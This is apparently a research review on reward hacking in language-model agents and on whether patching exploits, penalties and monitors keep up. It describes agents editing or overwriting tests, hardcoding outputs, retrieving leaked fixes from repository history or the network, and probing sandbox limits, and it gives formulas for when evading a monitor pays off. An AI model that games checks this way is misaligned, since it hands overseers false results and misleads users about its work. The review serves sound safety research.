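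displacement = (rise in harm through other channels) / (fall in harm through the closed channel).

A value of 0 means exploitation ended when the channel closed, and a value of 1 means all of it moved elsewhere. In the earlier world of three goods, protecting B saved 4 units of B but led to the loss of 4 units of C, so the value is 1.

Few experiments measure all of this. Harm is hard to quantify, so researchers usually count exploits, but a count gives the same weight to a trivial exploit and a ruinous one. They also need a list of channels so they can look for exploits that the patch doesn't cover. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) sorts the exploits of tool-using language models into six categories: reading leaked answers, tampering with the scoring, faking or skipping required steps, satisfying a superficial check, special-casing the visible tests, and disrupting the evaluation.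 Researchers also have to retrain the agent after the patch, because otherwise the experiment shows only what the agent already knew how to do.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes six toy environments in which a monitor catches one version of an exploit and misses another. Penalties failed to suppress the version the monitor missed, but the researchers had tuned the environments until this happened. The result therefore shows that exploitation can survive where the monitor misses it, but doesn't establish how often this happens. Wong, Engels and Nanda used less contrived settings in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They penalised a known exploit whenever a realistic monitor flagged it, and most training runs still ended in exploitation.

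### Seventy-two simulated rule systems

The most extensive test is SocioHack, the collection of simulated settings in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. Its 72 environments are systems of rules, such as airline fares, drug patents or bankruptcy law. Of these, 32 reconstruct real rules as they stood before certain known loopholes were closed. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those cases in invented worlds.

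The agent is a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each round of training goes as follows.

1. The agent reads the rules, the scoring criteria and all patches so far, and writes six plans for scoring well. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes.
2. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, acts as the simulator. It translates each plan into actions from a list the agent cannot see, works out the consequences and calculates a score.
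3. A plan that breaks a patch earns no reward. Any other plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more according to its rank among the six.
4. Training updates the agent. Gemini then turns each successful exploit into a written patch, which joins the rules for the next round.

The airline environment rewards a traveller for reaching a destination cheaply. One of the agent's plans was to buy a ticket with a connection in the traveller's real destination and skip the last flight. The traveller would take only hand luggage, because checked bags go on to the final stop, and would not attach frequent-flyer accounts to such bookings. This plan alone touched on nine of the ten amendments in the environment's answer key.

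A standard run lasts ten rounds and produces 60 plans. The researchers measured recall, the share of the historical amendments for which the agent had found the loophole:

| Method, with 60 plans each | Sees the patches | Trains between rounds | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, sampled once | No | No | 53.75% |
| Original model, prompted repeatedly | Yes | No | 42.81% |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | 61.25% |

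Of the strategies the trained agent found, 90.85% matched a real amendment. Four other models trained the same way reached a recall of 46 to 52%.

The original model found more than half of the loopholes without any patches to push it from one to the next, perhaps partly because it had read about them, so high recall alone does not establish displacement. The gap of 18 percentage points between the two methods that used patches is stronger evidence, and suggests that training helps an agent get around them. But the researchers report no run that trained without patches, so their results can't show how many loopholes the agent found because the patches had closed others.

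### Heavier penalties and other defences

The researchers then tried to suppress the loopholes by multiplying all the penalties already in the scoring criteria by factors from 0 to 20. In the social-media environment, for example, the agent normally lost 10 points if the platform removed its content and 100 if the platform suspended its account. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but recall stayed roughly flat, and the agent still found most of the historical loopholes at 20 times the normal penalty.

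This is weaker evidence against penalties than it seems, because these penalties applied to bad outcomes rather than the use of a loophole. A plan that avoids suspension incurs no penalty, however large the multiplier. Penalizing the exploit itself, as the 3-point deduction in the boat race did, would be a different test.

On three of the historical environments, the researchers also tried changes to the training method. Without any defence, the average recall was 0.70. Lowering the sampling temperature (the randomness with which the model picks its words) from 1.0 to 0.3 gave the best result, 0.57. That amounts to 17 of the 30 amendments instead of 21, a difference that could be partly chance. KL penalties of five strengths gave recalls between 0.67 and 0.73, which is unsurprising because the trusted policy could already find most of the loopholes.

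### A hundred rounds of patching

For five historical environments, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100:

| Rules | Distinct loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score | Plans that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 (the first) | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
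| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

On average, scores levelled off early while the number of loopholes kept rising. The researchers conclude that patching does not converge, because each patch redirects the search towards subtler loopholes.

The drug-patent run shows real displacement in its early rounds. American law once let a brand-name manufacturer delay the same generic competitor by 30 months several times. The first patch allowed only one such delay, as Congress did in 2003. The next patches limited settlements in which the manufacturer pays a competitor to wait, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches restricted the use of minor reformulations to extend protection, a practice Congress has debated but not banned. These are all different ways to delay generic competition, and the agent moved from one to the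 next in roughly the order that lawmakers and courts had addressed them.

Later in the long runs, many plans kept an old mechanism and changed only enough to comply with the wording of the patch. As a hypothetical example, if a patch banned paying a competitor to delay its product, a plan might instead pay that competitor generously for "marketing services", and the product would still arrive late. The researchers found this pattern in both the drug-patent and the credit-card environments, and attributed it to patches that restricted only the visible way a plan had earned its points.

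In such a case the patch never closed the original channel, so the exploit hasn't moved to a new one. The remedy is a better patch for the original channel, whereas displacement calls for a patch on the new one. SocioHack's count of distinct loopholes doesn't separate the two cases, so the 64 loopholes in drug patents may involve fewer than 64 channels. The patches also left the scoring criteria unchanged, so whatever made a mechanism score well in the first round still did so in the hundredth.

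### Does patching fail to converge?

The experiment gives the agent an unusual incentive to keep looking for new exploits. A plan that repeats a patched exploit earns nothing, and a plan that sets a new record earns a bonus. Most of the remaining reward depends on rank, so if the second-best of six plans scores 3 points, the best gets the same advantage whether it scores 4 or 4,000. The incentive to exploit therefore stays as strong when only trivial loopholes remain. With an ordinary reward, it would shrink as the loopholes yielded fewer points, and honest work might become the better choice.

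The scores are mixed evidence. For airline tickets and credit cards, the best score came in the first two rounds, so no later loophole was as profitable. For government purchasing, it came at round 50, halfway through the experiment. That exploit had presumably been available from the start, but the agent had not found it. So patching had not by then limited the agent to less profitable exploits.

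Falling scores may mean that the remaining exploits matter less, but the score is only a proxy. In the world of three goods, protecting B lowered both the proxy reward and the true value. SocioHack has no measure of true value against which to check its falling scores. A language model rated the severity of the strategies found, giving those in the historical environments an average of 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 4, but the paper doesn't report how severity changed as patches accumulated.

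The last column of the table fits less well with an endless supply of exploits. In four of the five environments, no plan passed in the final round, presumably because every plan violated at least one patch. Either the agent had run out of loopholes it could find, or the patches had become so restrictive that honest plans failed too. Both explanations remain open because the procedure never tests whether honest work still succeeds after a patch. One round of plans is also a small sample.

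The results also depend on language models as simulator and judge, so the researchers checked both against people. The judge that matched strategies to amendments agreed with the human verdict on 93 of 100 pairs, and people accepted the simulator's reading of a plan in 89.8% of their judgements. When the researchers asked the agent's model which of two plans the simulator would score higher, it was right only 53.7% of the time. They take this as evidence that the agent exploits the rules and not the simulator's quirks, although training can reinforce a quirk that a model cannot predict when asked. These checks don't cover the quality of the patches. Someone who knows patent law might have closed an exploit with one patch where Gemini tried several.

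Five runs of 100 rounds cannot distinguish an endless supply of loopholes from a large finite one. They show that 100 rounds of automatically written patches were not enough to end the exploitation when the scoring criteria stayed the same. Of the five, the basketball environment is the most likely to have been running out of loopholes, since it had only 12 in the whole run.

### Planted loopholes

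In the environments with planted loopholes, discovery levelled off sooner. The table shows the trained agent's recall after its first strategy, after its first five, and in total:

| Environments | First strategy | First five | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 44.4% | 57.2% | 61.3% |
| Planted, in invented worlds | 40.7% | 50.6% | 52.1% |

The researchers say this is because each planted environment concentrates its faults around a single loophole, while real rules contain many loopholes that interact. Their explanation fits the view that patching can finish when there are few channels, and it suggests that tests with planted exploits make patching look easier than it is.

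But the contrast is modest, since after the first five strategies recall rose by only 4 more points in the historical environments and by 1.5 in the invented worlds. Recall also doesn't count loopholes missing from the answer key. About a third of the distinct strategies in the planted environments matched no planted loophole, compared with 13% in the historical ones, so the agent had not stopped finding new ideas. Some of those ideas were probably poor, because the judge rated the feasibility of strategies in the invented worlds at only 1.9 out of 4. The researchers did not run any planted environment for 100 rounds, which would have been the more direct comparison.

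Experience with one set of patched rules also carried over to others. When tested on the planted environments, the best model trained only on the historical environments had a recall more than 15 points higher than models trained directly on the planted ones. Eurisko similarly kept its rules of thumb when the tournament's directors changed the game. Designers who patch a new system may therefore face an agent that learned to get around patches in another system.

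### Prohibitions and a way to report faults

An agent may exploit a test because it cannot pass honestly. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, studied nine programming problems whose tests were faulty, mostly because they rejected some correct answers. An agent could pass by hardcoding the expected outputs or by editing the test files, and Gomez counted both as reward hacking.

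The experiment independently varied whether the agent had a policy document that named prohibited acts, including both of these, and whether it had an escalation channel, a tool for reporting faults to a human reviewer. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each condition, for 360 runs per condition. A fifth condition had neither the document nor the tool, only a short instruction to avoid reward hacking.

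| Condition | Runs with reward hacking | Runs with hardcoding only | Runs with test-file edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | 50 | 35 |
| Escalation channel | 15.0% | 32 | 22 |
| Named prohibitions | 9.7% | 12 | 23 |
| Both | 5.3% | 4 | 15 |
| Short instruction | 16.9% | 17 | 44 |

In the first four conditions, there is no sign that one exploit replaced the other. When agents had both the prohibitions and the channel, the counts of test-file edits and hardcoding both fell, but hardcoding fell faster, so test-file edits rose from 41% to 79% of the hacking.

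In the last row, hardcoding fell by 33 runs and editing rose by 9, but the results for single models suggest this wasn't displacement. The rise came almost entirely from Gemini 3.5 Flash, which edited test files in 16 runs instead of 5 while its hardcoding stayed at 6, so it didn't replace one exploit with the other. Pooled counts can therefore suggest displacement that did not occur in any one agent, and they could also hide displacement that did.

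Reports seem to have replaced much of the hacking. With both measures, agents filed a report in 26.4% of runs, and none of those runs involved hacking. The share of problems that agents truly solved hardly changed, at 50.6% with neither measure and 52.5% with both. But a code-reading judge labeled 34 solutions as borderline shortcuts, up from 25, so a little exploitation may have shifted to a form that the count leaves out.

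Nobody retrained the models, so the experiment shows how existing agents respond to a rule, not what training would find after the rule was added. The document prohibited both of the acts that Gomez counted, so any displacement would have been to a third kind of exploit, which the count could miss. Many of the test edits were also arguably repairs, since 70 of the 95 runs with edited tests across the first four conditions ended with a correct solution. Runs in which an edited test passed a wrong answer were rare throughout, with 2 in the first condition and 3 in the fourth. The prompt that introduced the channel also told agents that reporting is always preferable to gaming the tests, so the effect of the channel includes the effect of that advice.

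With both measures in place, all 19 remaining cases came from the two Gemini models, and the other six models had none. A patch made of words can therefore work fully on some agents but only partly on others.

### Telling a model not to cheat

An earlier test of plain instructions had a bleaker result. For METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the organisation, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, gave OpenAI's model o3 the task of speeding up a program that trains language models. It added different instructions to the prompt, ran each version 20 times and recorded how often o3's first response planned an exploit. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

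| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a planned exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs each, the difference between 80% and 70% is two runs. METR asked o3 ten times whether one such exploit respected the user's intention and got "no" every time, so ignorance doesn't explain the behaviour. A participant in a one-week project sprint run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, later repeated the test. The model exploited the task in all ten runs, and clearer instructions did not help. Adding a one-sentence warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification cut this to three runs in ten.

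The newer models in Gomez's experiment responded less uniformly to the short instruction. It ended hacking by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which had hacked in 5 and 7 of their 45 runs respectively, but hacking by Gemini 3.5 Flash doubled from 11 runs to 22. The tasks differ too much from METR's to establish a trend, but an instruction that stops one model from hacking does not always stop another.

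Rogero argues that agents often escalate when one way of cheating is closed, moving from leaked answers on the web to code repositories and, in at least one case, to cyberattacks. Most of that sequence combines incidents involving different models and developers, so it doesn't show what a single agent does after a patch. The Qwen developers' training records are closer to a test of that.

METR suggested that when a monitor detects an exploit, developers should fix the scoring rather than punish the model. Thaman's results support this for models that receive no further training. Making the environments harder to exploit cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success on the tasks. In one case, o3 had copied the answers from a hidden folder of grading data. After Thaman removed the folder, o3 solved the task honestly. The exploit rate covers six categories of exploit, so it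 should have captured any shift from one category to another. However, models that almost never used exploits on the standard tasks used them more often on harder versions, so a model that solves an easy task honestly once an exploit is closed may look for another exploit on a hard task.

### Harm per remaining exploit

The number of exploits found cannot settle whether patching converges. Suppose each round reveals one new exploit, and the first does harm h before designers patch it. The total could grow in very different ways:

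| Harm of the exploit found after n patches | Harm of the 100th exploit | Total harm of the first 100 |
|---|---|---|
| h/2ⁿ | practically zero | 2h |
| h/(n + 1) | 0.01h | 5.2h |
| h | h | 100h |

In the first case, the total never exceeds 2h, so patching is finished for practical purposes even though exploits keep appearing. In the second, the total grows without limit, but very slowly. In the third, the loop only replaces one exploit with another. A graph of loopholes found against rounds of patching would show the same straight line in all three cases.

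The deciding evidence would be a plot of harm per remaining exploit against the number of patches. To produce it, researchers would need an environment like the boat race, with a hidden score for the true objective but far more channels to exploit. After each patch, they would train the agent until it stopped improving on the proxy, then measure how much true value it lost to exploitation. A second agent, trained for just as long without patches, would show how much of any change came from the extra training. They would also need to measure how well policies that don't exploit the proxy still perform, because patches that block all useful work would also reduce the harm per exploit to zero.

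## Whether patching keeps up in the training of coding agents

The agent gets stronger during training, so designers have to find and patch exploits at least as fast as it discovers new ones. The best evidence on whether they can comes from developers of coding agents, which are language models that read, edit and run software. Several of them have published the exploits their agents found and what they did in response.

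Many coding agents learn from real bugs that programmers have already fixed. Developers give the agent a copy of the project from before the fix and a description of the bug. They reward the agent if its version passes tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. But the original fix may still be in the project's version history, on the public web, or in a leftover copy on the same machine, and an agent that finds it can pass without fixing the bug itself.

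Patching can hold the number of open exploits steady without ever bringing it to zero. Suppose the agent discovers *a* new exploits in each training interval, and reviewers then find and close a fraction *d* of those still open. The number open before each review settles at *a*/*d*, which is 2.5 when *a* = 2 and *d* = 0.8. If a stronger agent discovers exploits twice as fast and reviewers find half as large a share, the number settles at 10.

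### The Qwen sequence

The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba has published one of the most detailed records. The first part, in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), dates from February:

1. Other researchers had noticed that a copied project could contain versions from after the fix. The Qwen team removed the branches, tags and online links that led to them.
2. Later in training, as the agents grew more capable, they began to fetch the missing history over the network. Some tried to reconnect the project to its online original, and others tried to download the history separately.
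3. The team kept the network on because agents need it to install packages and read documentation. It blocked any command that combined a repository's address with a network tool, and told the agent that the action was prohibited.
4. The team then read records of the agents' behaviour and found exploitation "effectively eliminated".

The average run grew from 50 turns to 130 during training with the rule in force, which is more consistent with sustained work than with quick retrieval. But the finding in step 4 is based on the developers' own reading of an unstated number of runs. A rule that matches particular words in a command can also miss the same action when it is written differently.

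The second part came in June, in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team was now training a different model, Qwen-Turbo, in an environment it had already hardened. It had removed later history and switched off the network for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review then looked for suspect behaviour in full records of the agent's runs. The table shows five of the seven kinds it found:

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Share of those runs that passed the tests |
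|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the testing software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The team concludes that hardening reduced the advantage of the older channels, while actively seeking out the answer still helped agents pass. That is plausible, but the comparison does not account for task difficulty. If agents turn to shortcuts mainly on hard tasks, they would pass less often on those tasks anyway. A behaviour with a below-average pass rate may therefore still help the agent, and the true advantage of retrieving a solution may be larger than 12 points.

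The team responded with a monitor that checks the commands, network use and file access in each run against a list of forbidden patterns and penalises any run that matches. Each entry in the list specifies the evidence to look for, the leak it would indicate and what to do about it. After each training interval, a reviewing agent reads a sample of new runs, prioritising those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. The team adds new exploits that recur to the list and resumes training.

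The table below gives the averages on three versions of SWE-bench, the software repair test. The last row is the sum of the two rows above it.

| Share of runs | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without triggering it | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

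Successful exploits fell by 28 points and clean solutions rose by 20, so honest work seems to have replaced most of the exploitation. The total pass rate still fell by almost 8 points, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have thought the monitor had made the agent worse. The tests were also misleading during training, where the unmonitored agent's pass rate could stay high while its clean performance dropped sharply.

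### Exploits outside the list

In these figures, a solution counts as clean if it passed the tests and matched no pattern on the list. Unlisted exploits that passed the tests therefore count as clean, so the rate of successful exploits is at least 0.56% and the rate of honest solutions is at most 60.53%. This miscounting matters more for the monitored agent because training penalised only the listed patterns, so an unlisted exploit kept its full reward.

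Unlisted exploits probably don't account for the whole 20-point gain. The reviewing agent concentrates on successful runs, so it would repeatedly encounter an exploit that accounted for a fifth of all runs. But it could easily miss one that accounted for 2%, and 2% would be more than three times the reported rate of successful exploitation.

Looking up the fix elsewhere, the kind of behaviour the February rule targeted, appeared again in the next published record. The two Qwen reports don't follow one agent through successive patches, so they can't show that the rule failed. Rogero counts the Qwen agents among the year's examples of agents trying to work around a block. Similarly, OpenAI's agents found a new route in 2026, days after a patch had closed an earlier one.

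### Whether any fixed reward can last

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward function can stay effective as the agent improves, so developers must keep rebuilding the checks alongside the agent. The team calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective. It cites Skalse and colleagues in support, but their theorem doesn't show that training will find an exploit.

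*The Verification Horizon* also appeals to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. But the theorem doesn't rule out checking particular programs for particular tasks, which is what a developer needs to do.

The training records support the case against patching better than either theorem does. Each time, the team found that defences that closed the known leaks were insufficient when it looked at a more capable or different agent. But these are a few cases from one company, and all of them involve tasks whose answers already existed somewhere.

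The same paper describes a case in which the team countered an exploit by improving the measurement instead of adding a constraint. Agents building web pages earned reward from a judge that looked at the source code and still images, and they learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The team replaced this judge with one that operates the page in a browser and scores what happens. Code length then stayed stable and test scores were higher. In SocioHack, by contrast, the designers patched the rules and did not change the scoring criteria.

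If the Qwen team is right, patching never ends but can work for as long as developers keep patching. This is less pessimistic than Arbital's happiness story, in which the AI eventually prevents its programmers from changing its goal.

### Similar leaks at other developers

In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models with 27 billion parameters on a mix of office and programming tasks. In one group of programming tasks, CodeWorld, the agent had to add whole features to existing software. The finished code was still in build folders, installed packages and caches, and agents copied it.

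In one early run, this happened in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts but 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The second figure matters more because training reinforces what earns a reward. It is higher because honest success was rare. In an initial screening, about 83% of the CodeWorld tasks were not solved in any of eight attempts. When tasks are hard, an exploit that is uncommon across all attempts can therefore make up much of what the agent learns from.

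The researchers removed the leaked copies and protected the test files. They don't report the rate of exploitation after the repair, so their account doesn't show whether agents found other copies.

Their office tasks needed three repairs in succession. The fault lay in a grader, itself a language model, that gave high marks to runs full of invalid commands. One run earned full marks although the software had rejected 90 of its commands. Such errors spread until the reward collapsed, and each time the researchers returned to an earlier version of the model and changed the rules:

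| Repair | Restarted from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Deduct 0.1 points for each malformed command | Step 70 | Performance had degraded again by step 146 |
| Also halve the length limit and cut the turn limit from 150 to 50 | Step 130 | Reward had collapsed again by step 187 |
| Also end the run with no reward at the first malformed command | Step 170 | Training remained stable to step 270 |

The malformed commands were more a defect that the grader tolerated than a clever exploit, but the sequence is still a patching loop, and it appears to have ended. Ending the run worked where a small penalty had not. The last repair held for at least 100 steps, compared with 76 and 57 for the earlier ones, which is encouraging but not a large margin.

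Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative check in *SWE-Master*. Their agent tried to read the answer from the project's history, as the developers of MiMo-V2-Flash, another language model, had already seen theirs do. The SWE-Master team blocked the two commands involved throughout training and returned a warning whenever the agent tried them. They then lifted the block and tested the model on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

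The fully trained model solved 58.4% of tasks with the block lifted and 61.4% with it in place. The researchers identified 28 attempts to exploit the history, down from 51 before reinforcement learning. The model solved 57% of the tasks on which it made those attempts, about the same as its overall rate. Song and colleagues suggest that the model never learned to use the commands well because they never worked in training.

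The coding agent kept most of its performance when the block was removed, whereas in the experiment with the game Snake, an agent trained behind a shield did worse without it than one trained with no shield. But the test covered only the two blocked commands, and the agent had network access for installing software. The researchers also did not continue training after lifting the block, and doing so might have taught the agent to exploit the history.

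The evidence that each patch held varies a good deal:

| Record | Patch | How the developers checked it |
|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | Block on fetching history over the network | They read records of runs |
| *The Verification Horizon* | Penalties for a growing list of patterns | They counted what the monitor flagged |
| Zhang and colleagues, programming tasks | Removal of leaked code and protection of tests | They give no later rate |
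| Zhang and colleagues, office tasks | An immediate end to runs with malformed commands | They trained for another 100 steps |
| Song and colleagues | Block on two history commands | They lifted the block and tested again |

In every case, the people who checked the patch were the people who had written it.

### Harder tasks bring exploits back

The Reward Hacking Benchmark, which Thaman published in May 2026, measures how effective hardening is across 13 models on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs.

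Four hardening measures together cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, a reduction of 87.7%, with success practically unchanged. The measures were randomising intermediate results, checking each step, protecting the grading process and restricting access to files. Protecting the grading process was the most effective single measure, but it reduced exploits by only 41.5%. Restricting file access reduced them by 36.9%. A developer who stopped after the most effective patch would have left more than half of the exploitation in place.

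More capable models did not always exploit more. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, 88.5%, and no detected exploits on the standard tasks. OpenAI's o3 succeeded almost as often, at 87.9%, but used exploits in 11.8% of runs. Post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, may explain part of the difference. Two DeepSeek models share the same design and initial training, but one had an exploit rate of 0.6% and the other, whose post-training consisted of reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%.

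Difficulty had a more consistent effect. Thaman made the tasks harder without adding any new way to cheat, so that an honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 19.6% for o3. This is a problem for training because developers tend to choose tasks near the limit of what the agent can do. Zhang and colleagues' sampling method, for example, favours tasks that the agent has solved about a quarter of the time. The tasks therefore get harder as the agent improves, and its incentive to cheat may not decline.

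Thaman did not retrain any model in the hardened environments, so the fall to 0.8% is weak evidence of what an agent would discover after thousands more attempts. Thaman calls the measured rates lower bounds and expects hardening to bring diminishing returns unless evaluators keep adapting it to stronger models.

### Current models in a sealed environment

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether current models still look for leaked answers when there are none to find. The November study used 20 unpublished tasks from three large projects: the Linux operating system, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler collection LLVM. Gui removed all later history, cut off the network and made the files read-only. Eight models attempted each task three times, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a separate baseline.

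Nearly every model tried to find the answer. The attempts fell into three levels of severity:

- *Low:* looking for later versions in the project's ordinary history or online.
- *High:* searching the raw storage beneath that history for discarded versions.
- *Critical:* searching the rest of the machine for a newer copy or the hidden tests, or probing the limits of the sealed environment.

In one run, a DeepSeek model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be stored somewhere. It worked through all three levels before returning to the task. A GLM model remembered that the real project contained a fix and tried to download it. After every attempt failed, it worked out a fix by analysing the code.

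None of these attempts could succeed, so the study measures the tendency to search for an answer, not the rate of successful exploitation. Gui also chose tasks hard enough to provoke such behaviour. Some flagged actions are ambiguous, such as listing the installed software, which was a normal part of the repair on one task.

Newer models did not consistently look for leaks less often. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, MiniMax-M2.7 and the later MiniMax-M3.1-Flash each made attempts on nine. Kimi K2.7 made none apart from that ambiguous software search, while Kimi K3 made attempts on four. MiMo-V2.6-Flash also made attempts on four, so its developers' thorough search of their own training environments did not stop it from looking for leaks in another one.

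Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. Song and colleagues' results fit that explanation, since their agent made fewer attempts after training where those attempts never worked. But Gui had no access to the models' training records, and a capable agent might also search for an existing fix because programmers often do. If leaks do create the habit, a late patch closes one channel but leaves an agent ready to use the next.

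The baseline model made almost no suspicious attempts, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models have overcome the reward hacking that users had reported. But Jain, of the coding-software company Cursor, reports that the same model, Opus 4.8, retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro at its "Max" setting. Jain's environment gave access to the project's history and the web, whereas Gui's did not. Gui also counted routine browsing of the history as honest work.

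When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the 63% refers to the tasks solved in the 87.1% run, the model had retrieved the fix on about 55% of all tasks and derived it on 32%. The sealed score would then imply that the model could solve roughly three quarters of the retrieved tasks without the leak, unless it found leaks that Cursor had missed. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

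### An audit that could settle the question

Results from different tests can't show whether successive models are getting easier or harder to patch, because the differences may come from the environments as much as from the models. Claude Opus 4.5 had no detected exploits on Thaman's standard tasks. Rogero reports that METR found Opus 4.6 attempting exploits in about 80% of runs on an early version of another programming test, MirrorCode. Opus 4.8 retrieved most of its answers in Cursor's audit but hardly looked for any in Gui's.

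A series of audits by people who did not write the patches, repeated for each new generation of models, would settle whether patching keeps up. The auditors would need access to the training environments and to records of rewarded runs. They would build their own list of exploits from those records and keep it out of training, so that the developers could not penalise everything on it. They would test each new model in both the old environments and the newly patched ones, at a difficulty matched to its ability. Results in the old environments would show whether the model had become better at finding exploits, and results in the patched ones would show whether the patches had made up for it.

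The main result would be the share of rewarded runs that depended on an exploit, reported with the honest success rate and the hours reviewers spent. Patching would be keeping up if that share stayed level or fell from one generation to the next for the same amount of work, and falling behind if the share rose or stayed level only because reviewing took more and more work.

Cursor's audit and Gui's study each provide part of this. Cursor examined successful runs by another company's model, but on a public benchmark rather than in that company's training environments. Gui used private tasks and compared several generations of models, but could not observe training. Gui left out OpenAI's models because they did not work with the test software, and the Qwen models because it was unclear which version the online service was running. The Qwen team's published figures therefore still lack an outside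 check.

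## Whether violations can be detected reliably

Penalties, blocks and reviewers can stop an exploit only if something detects it. Detection has to be more reliable when honest work earns the agent less, so a monitor that is accurate enough for one task may be useless on a harder one.

### What the agent stands to gain

Suppose an undetected exploit earns 1, and honest work earns 1 with probability h and otherwise nothing. The monitor catches an exploit with probability d, and a caught exploit costs the agent p. Exploiting then pays when

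(1 − d) − d·p > h.

Take h = 0.4 and p = 0, so that a caught exploit earns nothing but costs nothing either. At d = 0.5 the exploit earns 0.5 on average and pays. At d = 0.9 it earns 0.1 and doesn't. But on a hard task with h = 0.05, exploiting pays even at d = 0.9. To remove the incentive, the monitor must catch at least a share (1 − h)/(1 + p) of exploits:

| Chance of honest success | Share to catch if p = 0 | If p = 1 | If p = 4 |
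|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 30% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 47.5% | 19% |

A heavy penalty is a poor substitute for a good monitor because it also falls on honest work that the monitor wrongly flags. If the monitor flags a share f of honest attempts, honest work earns (1 − f)h − f·p on average, where h is the average reward for an honest attempt that isn't flagged and p is the penalty. With h = 0.05, f = 0.05 and p = 4, this is about −0.15, and the agent does best by not attempting the task.

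No penalty deters exploitation in a channel that nobody monitors, because d is 0 there and exploiting earns 1 however large p is. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) gives the example of a check that examines only the final answer and so cannot distinguish an answer the agent worked out from one it stole. Deterrence is therefore specific to a channel. A monitor that catches 95% of attempts to edit the tests gives the agent no reason to avoid looking up the solution, and the incentive to look it up is greatest on the tasks the agent is least likely to solve.

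Penalising exploits on one task can also reduce them on tasks where no penalty applies. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers penalised a model for cheating at an arithmetic game, where it could tamper with the test program. Heavier penalties also cut its exploit rate on two sets of ordinary programming problems, from 38% to 15% and from 14% to 3%. The deterrent effect carried over to new tasks, which is a weaker result than carrying over to new kinds of exploit.

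### A model that can overwrite its own tests

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* tested how good a monitor has to be in practice. Wong, Engels and Nanda first described the paper's coding experiments in *Steering RL Training* (2025). They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems whose prompts said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the answer. If the model's code defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one. Nobody told the model about this loophole, and before training it tried to use it in only 0.09% of answers.

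The model found the exploit after 80 to 100 training steps in every run. By the end, 79% of its answers passed only its own version of the tests. Another 14% were correct but also replaced the tests.

The researchers then added monitors and compared two ways of handling a flagged answer. One was a penalty equal in size to the reward for a correct answer. The other was screening, which dropped the answer from the training update so that the model learned nothing from it.

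Both responses worked when the monitor used the true labels. Exploitation was about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening, and the models solved more problems than one trained without a loophole. As exploitation rose slightly under screening, the model also replaced the tests in correct answers more often, which the monitor did not count as exploitation.

Less accurate monitors gave less even results:

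- *True labels with 10% flipped at random.* With the penalty, one run in three ended in exploitation, for an average rate of 15%.
- *A probe*, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. It was only 80% accurate during training, but no penalised run ended in exploitation. One screened run did.
- *A language model acting as judge.* Its accuracy during training was about 50%, but it caught roughly 85–95% of exploits. The penalty still gave protection, while two of the three screened runs ended in exploitation.

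The judge's result fits the incentive sum, in which catching exploits matters more than overall accuracy. But its many false alarms meant that the model learned less about programming. Across all the runs, coding performance was worse with less accurate monitors. At equal accuracy, screening reduced performance by about 2.3 percentage points less than penalties did, but it failed more often, with exploitation exceeding 20% in four screened runs and one penalised run. When a monitor screens out most of a batch, the few exploits it misses make up much of what the model learns from.

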